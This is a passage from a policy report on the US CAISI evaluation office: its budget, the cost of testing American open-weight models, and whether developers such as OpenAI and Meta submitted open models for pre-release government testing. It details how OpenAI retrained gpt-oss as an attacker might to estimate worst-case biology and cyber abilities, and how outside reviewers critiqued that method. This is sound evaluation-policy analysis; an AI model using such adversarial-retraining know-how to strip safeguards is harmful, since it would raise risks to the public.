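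CAISI's agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, draws on the same small staff. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* describes CAISI's support for USAi, a platform where agencies try out AI models. MeriTalk reported that CAISI would choose and interpret benchmarks for USAi and do hands-on testing. This work can help agencies choose models, but it occupies evaluators who could otherwise test unreleased ones.

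### How much work American open models would add

NIST had counted more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about 24 a year since the first access agreements in August 2024. It has not explained how large an evaluation is. Some may have been a few days' work on a slightly changed version of a model, and others may have taken months. Published reports are much rarer, and NIST's target for 2027 is eight with the requested increase and four without it.

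No official count of American open-weight releases appears to exist. Counting every upload would exaggerate CAISI's workload, because thousands of the models online are altered copies of others. It is better to start with the companies that train their own models and publish the weights, or plan to. The best known in the United States are Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Meta, Nvidia and Reflection AI. If each published three new models a year, CAISI would have 21 to test. Three a year is only an assumption, since some may publish more and others none.

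If CAISI tested only models close to the best open ones, the number might fall to four. It could fall further, since CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, was probably the most capable open-weight model in June 2026. The table assumes one week for standard tests, 30 days for a test that includes retraining, and $1 million of computing for each field in which CAISI retrains a model.

| Testing policy | Models a year | Testing time | Retraining cost |
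|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tests on every model | 21 | 21 weeks | None |
| Retraining every model in one field | 21 | 630 days | $21 million |
| Retraining near-frontier models in one field | 4 | 120 days | $4 million |
| Retraining near-frontier models in biology and cyber | 4 | 120 days, with twice the chips | $8 million |

Running standard tests on all 21 models would nearly double CAISI's past rate of evaluations, but renting the servers would cost only about $230,000. Retraining all 21 in a single field would cost twice CAISI's annual appropriation of $10 million, and retraining just four models in two fields would cost $8 million.

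Screening models with cheaper tests first would cut the cost, but CAISI would still have to fit the testing into its schedule. Two open models released in the same month would need two teams. Reuters reported that CAISI has a role in the administration's separate review of closed models, which can also take up to 30 days.

### Whether the capacity is enough

Most people who have commented publicly think CAISI needs more money. IFP estimated that a "limited" version of the office, able to run its core tests on new American and foreign models, would need $26 million a year, and one equipped for all its tasks $84 million. Even the administration's request would therefore pay for little more than the limited version. Representative Obernolte put the eventual need at close to $100 million. Goldman reported that the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, also considers CAISI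 underfunded compared with similar institutes abroad. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money, though it already works with CAISI and may have its own reasons to prefer a strong federal tester.

Some of the criticism concerns CAISI's independence, which a larger budget wouldn't guarantee. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Goldman that evaluations could become "another political tool".

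In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. Liu objects that under the June order the NSA's director both sets the cyber threshold and decides which models cross it, with no outside check. Liu accepts that another assessor would add time and cost. The proposal concerns the review that now exempts open models, but CAISI could probably use the same centres to test an open model that a developer submitted voluntarily.

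There is also a reasonable case for keeping CAISI small. NIST describes it as a "startup within government", and it has completed dozens of evaluations on a small budget. Developers already test general abilities well, as IFP acknowledges, so CAISI can concentrate on dangerous ones. IFP also expects a good set of tests to last for years, so the staff who built them could move on to running them. Such a long life is doubtful in biology, where Ellison and colleagues found that many existing tests are no longer very informative.

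A small office can work well if it mainly checks developers' own tests. For an open-weight model, CAISI would ask the developer to do the retraining and show its results, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and would repeat only the parts that looked doubtful. CAISI could afford this on its present budget, but developers would have to be willing to pay for the retraining, and a start-up might find it harder than CAISI would to spare $1 million for each field.

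## Which American developers have submitted an open model

NIST has not named any American open-weight model that CAISI tested before release. OpenAI and Meta, whose recent open releases are the best documented, do not appear to have reported such a test either. OpenAI came closest with gpt-oss in August 2025, when it retrained the model as an attacker might and let two outside nonprofits and an academic check the method. For most other developers, the public record shows little beyond whether they have an access agreement.

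### Tests that are easy to mistake for a pre-release test

In a pre-release test, testers get the model while the developer can still decide not to publish it. CAISI's work on American models also includes other tests, which can look like pre-release tests in official documents.

CAISI has tested at least one American open-weight model after its release. Its evaluation of DeepSeek, published on 30 September 2025, used gpt-oss as one of four American reference models, alongside GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Anthropic's Opus 4. OpenAI had posted the gpt-oss weights on 5 August, about two weeks before DeepSeek released V3.1, the newest Chinese model in the comparison. CAISI therefore almost certainly used the publicly available weights, which didn't require OpenAI's help, and its results came too late to stop the release.

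The comparison also showed that CAISI's benchmarks run on an American open model without difficulty. But the American models in CAISI's 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 were mainly closed, so the public has little recent information from CAISI about American open models, even those already available.

CAISI also tests closed models from companies that publish open ones. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had worked with CAISI for more than a year to evaluate its models' cyber, chemical, biological and other security-related abilities. The only product it described CAISI attacking was ChatGPT Agent, which is closed, so the statement doesn't establish that CAISI examined everything OpenAI released in that time. Tests of a closed model give some information about an open model from the same company, particularly if the developer trained the open model on the closed one's outputs,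 but they don't show what strangers could do by retraining the open model.

### How outsiders reviewed gpt-oss

Sam Altman announced in March 2025 that OpenAI would publish its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. In July OpenAI postponed the release indefinitely over security concerns, according to heise's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. OpenAI published the two gpt-oss models on 5 August.

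Before the release, OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its malicious fine-tuning, in which it retrained the model to estimate the worst an attacker could do with it. The reviewers were METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems; SecureBio; and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois. According to OpenAI's model card, they received an early draft of the research paper and unpublished details of the training data, and could question the researchers in a one-hour session.

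METR (2025) later published its own account of the process. Before making its recommendations, METR saw results only from a trial run on o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI then ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two open models, with the recommendations in mind. METR reviewed the method and, later, the published results, but it did not test gpt-oss.

OpenAI limited the review to recommendations that bore on catastrophic risk and would improve either the testing or the effort to draw out the model's dangerous abilities. OpenAI also had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not assess the model's abilities as a whole or judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

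The review also left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gave the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the result, which other people then develop further. An open model could realistically become more dangerous this way without anyone intending harm until the last step.

### What the reviewers changed

METR's most important questions concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which a model has to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI considered close to its "High" risk threshold, had beaten the expert baseline on all four biology tests except ProtocolQA. Whether OpenAI classified a new model as High could therefore depend heavily on this test, and METR wanted OpenAI to check it.

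An earlier version of the test overestimated the models' scores, so OpenAI corrected it and retested every model. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss further on the skill, using biology procedures into which o3 had inserted errors. Without that training, a low score might only have meant that OpenAI had trained the model on the wrong material.

OpenAI then added TroubleshootingBench, a test of 156 questions, three on each of 52 laboratory procedures. Scientists wrote up the procedures from their own lab work, and none were available online. ProtocolQA, by contrast, relies on published procedures, which a model may have seen in training. Twelve experts with doctorates took TroubleshootingBench to set a baseline. The 80th-percentile expert scored 36.4%, and every model scored lower.

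Other recommendations led OpenAI to update an old virology test, state its assumptions about attackers more clearly, and report how often the model failed because it refused rather than because it lacked the ability. OpenAI also tried a stronger harness in the cyber tests.

OpenAI counted 22 recommendations and acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers marked highly urgent. METR counted 17 of its own, six of them highly urgent, and judged that OpenAI had carried out eight and partly met a ninth. The two tallies are inconsistent, because METR's 17 would leave only five recommendations for the other reviewers, who would need to have made six of the highly urgent ones. OpenAI may have combined or relabelled some recommendations.

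The model card explains why OpenAI rejected three urgent recommendations. One was to let the model attempt every test several times and keep the best result. OpenAI had already done this in part of its testing and expected little gain from extending it to every test. Another was to stop using ProtocolQA to decide the risk level, because it imperfectly reflects real laboratory work. OpenAI kept it because it measured something the other tests missed.

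The third rejected recommendation concerned attackers who use a closed model where it will help and turn to an open model only for the questions the closed one refuses. A reviewer wanted OpenAI to measure how much gpt-oss would add for such an attacker. OpenAI replied that its closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in questions in its tests, so the measurement would reveal little. That is a fair reason not to run that particular test, but closed models do refuse openly harmful requests, and OpenAI's answer leaves it unclear how much gpt-oss would help with those.

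METR was least satisfied with OpenAI's explanation of the High threshold. It asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI described a "holistic process" that takes account of test results, possible attackers and safeguards. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not disclose them. Outsiders could therefore check how OpenAI measured the model, but not how bad a result would have stopped the release.

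All the changes OpenAI listed were to its tests, retraining experiments or reporting. Neither account describes a change to the published weights. METR had also made one low-priority suggestion for reducing the risk, but did not count it among the recommendations OpenAI carried out.

### What SecureBio tested

SecureBio commented on the method and also tested the retrained model, using question sets, written biological design problems, tasks for AI agents and manual probing. It compared the model with DeepSeek R1-0528, which OpenAI treated as the most capable open-weight model at the time.

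Two stronger Chinese open models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, came out while OpenAI was still working. OpenAI ran follow-up comparisons on its own and found both competitive with the retrained gpt-oss in biology. SecureBio's baseline was therefore out of date before the release. Any government test lasting a month would have the same problem and would need to repeat its comparisons shortly before it ended.

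OpenAI did not cover all risk categories equally well. Its framework treats biology and chemistry as one category, but all five of the main tests listed under it concern biology. A government tester with chemists could have filled this gap. OpenAI did not retrain the model for a third category, AI self-improvement, because it thought the model was "not close to high capability" there and further training was unlikely to change this.

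### Whether the government was involved

None of the three named reviewers is a government body. OpenAI's release post mentions only a review by "external experts" and work with early partners such as AI Sweden and the French telecoms company Orange. The partners' work was about using the models, but it shows that OpenAI could share them with outside organisations before publishing them.

CAISI and its British counterpart were both testing closed OpenAI products that summer. OpenAI described this work five weeks after releasing gpt-oss and did not mention the open models. If either institute had tested them, OpenAI would have had good reason to say so, because it named its outside reviewers in the model card and a government test would have been more reassuring than any of their reviews.

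Even the private review was not fully independent. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve METR's published account. METR said this process did not alter its conclusions, but OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to differences between the published paper and an unpublished draft. A CAISI test, under a secret access agreement, might not have been more open.

OpenAI later released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that classify content according to a written policy. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that its earlier worst-case tests also applied to these models, because it had made them by fine-tuning gpt-oss without adding biological or cybersecurity data. This was reasonable, since an attacker could already retrain the original gpt-oss. The same argument would not justify skipping tests on a new, more capable open model.

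### Meta and Muse Glimmer

Meta is the clearest example of a developer releasing an open model while the government was asking to see its models. In June 2026 the administration was pressing the company by e-mail to submit its most capable models for review, according to *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Meta released Muse Glimmer on 10 August. Six days earlier, officials had presented the August framework, which exempted open models, to Meta and other companies. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes a model with 30 billion weights that Meta distilled from its larger Muse model, training the small model to imitate the large one. Meta intended it to run on people's own computers, for example as a coding assistant, and published it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which places few restrictions on users.

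Meta gave Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, access to Muse Glimmer before its public release for benchmarking. Hugging Face also had software ready to run the model on the day of release, so it presumably had some of the technical details in advance. Meta evidently had no practical difficulty sharing the model early, though this was not security testing.

According to the model card that Nvidia hosts, Meta reported results on safety benchmarks and on chemistry and biology. A benchmark score doesn't show what the model could do after retraining, and the card doesn't disclose the data used in testing.

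The case for a government test of Muse Glimmer was fairly weak. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) gave it 35 points on an index of general ability, level with or slightly below existing open models such as Kimi K2.5 (36) and Qwen3.6 27B (38). Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.2 scored 57. A general index can't rule out unusual skill in hacking or biology, but nothing in those scores suggests that Muse Glimmer was the first open model to reach a dangerous level.

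The case would be much stronger if Meta opened Muse Spark. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that when Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it planned to publish the weights. Constantin pointed out that the open-source exemption in the European Union's AI Act does not cover frontier models, so publishing the weights would not free Meta from the Act's requirements for such models. The American framework, by contrast, exempts a model because it is open, according to people who saw the framework.

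Meta's safety report on the first Muse Spark describes a risk assessment done before release. Apollo Research, an outside safety lab that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, also tested the model. Meta would still need to test retrained copies before releasing the weights of a model in that family.

### Google, Microsoft and xAI

Google, Microsoft and xAI signed their access agreements in May 2026, so the agreements could not have covered pre-release testing of any open models they had already published. In August 2025, for example, Google released a very small Gemma model, with 270 million weights, and xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5, which it had previously kept closed.

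The agreements could have covered any open model that these companies released after May, but NIST has not named any. The companies' model cards may include more about particular releases. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks*, OpenAI's paper on gpt-oss, noted that Google had mainly reported how often older Gemma models refused harmful requests.

### Nvidia and the smaller developers

Nvidia, whose main family of open models is Nemotron, does not appear to have announced an access agreement. On 29 April 2026, Amazon's cloud business began offering four Nemotron models and both gpt-oss models in GovCloud, its service for American agencies and their contractors, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT OSS and NVIDIA Nemotron Models Available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Agencies choose GovCloud for the security of its computers, and a model's availability there doesn't show whether CAISI has measured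 what the model could do for an attacker.

NIST has not announced an access agreement with IBM, the Allen Institute for AI or Arcee AI. IBM publishes the Granite models, mainly for businesses. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, publishes the Olmo models together with their training data and code. Arcee AI, a start-up, released the first of its Trinity models in December 2025.

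The table shows what is known about each developer. "Unclear" means that the answer can't be determined from NIST's announcements, though individual model cards may contain more information.

| Developer and open models | Access agreement | Government test before release | Risks covered | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: gpt-oss | Since August 2024 | None reported | Biology, cyber, AI self-improvement | SecureBio tested the model; METR and Daniel Kang reviewed the method |
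| Meta: Muse Glimmer | None announced | None reported | Chemistry, biology, general safety | Artificial Analysis, for general ability only |
| Google: Gemma | Since May 2026 | NIST names none | Mainly refusals, in older releases | Unclear |
| Microsoft: Phi | Since May 2026 | NIST names none | Unclear | Unclear |
| xAI: older Grok models | Since May 2026 | NIST names none | Unclear | Unclear |
| Nvidia: Nemotron | None announced | NIST names none | Unclear | Unclear |
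| IBM: Granite | None announced | NIST names none | Unclear | Unclear |
| Allen Institute for AI: Olmo | None announced | NIST names none | Unclear | Unclear |
| Arcee AI: Trinity | None announced | NIST names none | Unclear | Unclear |

### How much silence proves

CAISI has not identified most of the models it has tested. By May 2026 its own reports had covered seven models by name: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024, and five Chinese open-weight models since. OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts from September 2025 add ChatGPT Agent and two versions of Claude Opus. Even if NIST's total of more than 40 evaluations includes all ten, about 30 others remain. System cards may identify some of them, but the rest could include an American open-weight model.

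NIST's list of CAISI's publications therefore indicates what CAISI has been willing to publish, but it is poor evidence of what CAISI has tested. Through June 2026, the open-weight models that CAISI had singled out for evaluation in those publications were Chinese. Publication paused around then, so the lack of NIST publications about later models is even weaker evidence that CAISI didn't test them.

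A developer's silence is stronger evidence that no test took place, because developers can usually decide what to put in a model card. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the developer would have been to mention a government test. Suppose the initial estimate is a 20% chance that CAISI privately tested a model. If the developer would have mentioned a test 80% of the time, its silence should lower that estimate to about 5%. If it would have mentioned a test only 20% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 17%.

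These percentages are only illustrations, but gpt-oss is closer to the first case, because OpenAI described its outside reviewers at length and has publicised its work with CAISI. A small developer whose model card consists mainly of benchmark scores and usage instructions is closer to the second.

CAISI could quite plausibly have tested an OpenAI or Google model privately, because both companies have access agreements and already have staff and legal terms in place for sharing unreleased models. A private test is less plausible for Arcee or the Allen Institute, although CAISI could test a model under a one-off arrangement. The agreements' confidentiality terms could also prevent a company from disclosing a test, particularly a classified one, but nobody outside the agreements knows whether they do.

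### Why developers might not submit

None of these developers appears to have publicly explained why it did not submit a particular open model. Their reasons can only be inferred from what they and people close to the process have said about open releases in general.

The simplest explanation is that nobody asked them. The administration's known pressure on Meta concerned its most capable models, which were closed. A source told Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the August framework. CAISI's access agreements are a separate route, but a small company could easily have concluded from the coverage that the government did not want to see open models.

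Meta has given the clearest sign that it wants less government involvement. On the day it released Muse Glimmer, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg called for lower American barriers to open models so they could compete with Chinese ones, and said more releases would follow soon, according to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). He also wrote that Meta's board could define safety criteria for the company's models, according to SiliconANGLE. A board can set strict criteria, but it answers to the same company that wants to publish the models and lacks access to classified knowledge about attackers.

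Delay matters more for open models than for closed ones in one respect, because their developers compete for users who can switch to another free model within minutes. Two strong Chinese rivals appeared during the few weeks that OpenAI postponed gpt-oss. OpenAI's limit of 14 business days on the reviewers' recommendations suggests that it was unwilling to let the review delay the release for long. But the postponement shows that a large developer can wait when it thinks the risk justifies it.

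Testing costs depend on whether CAISI only runs the model or also retrains it. gpt-oss-120b can run on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, so at $2 an hour CAISI could have run it continuously for a month for about $1,440. Retraining is far more expensive. OpenAI used 2.1 million chip-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, which would cost about $4.2 million at the same price. Spending $1 million to retrain it in one dangerous field would add about a quarter to that cost, and retraining it in both biology and cyber would add about half. These figures leave out staff, data and failed experiments, so the real cost would be higher.

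Legal uncertainty probably matters too. TechCentral.ie quoted Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, complaining that the United States still has no "statutory, predictable process" for evaluating frontier models, and that a framework covering only closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a few companies. An open-weight developer that volunteered would take on uncertainty that its exemption lets it avoid.

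Some open-model companies may want a test anyway. Nolan reported a fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models if open ones have no way to earn the same approval. But NIST does not appear to have announced a procedure for small developers to request a test.
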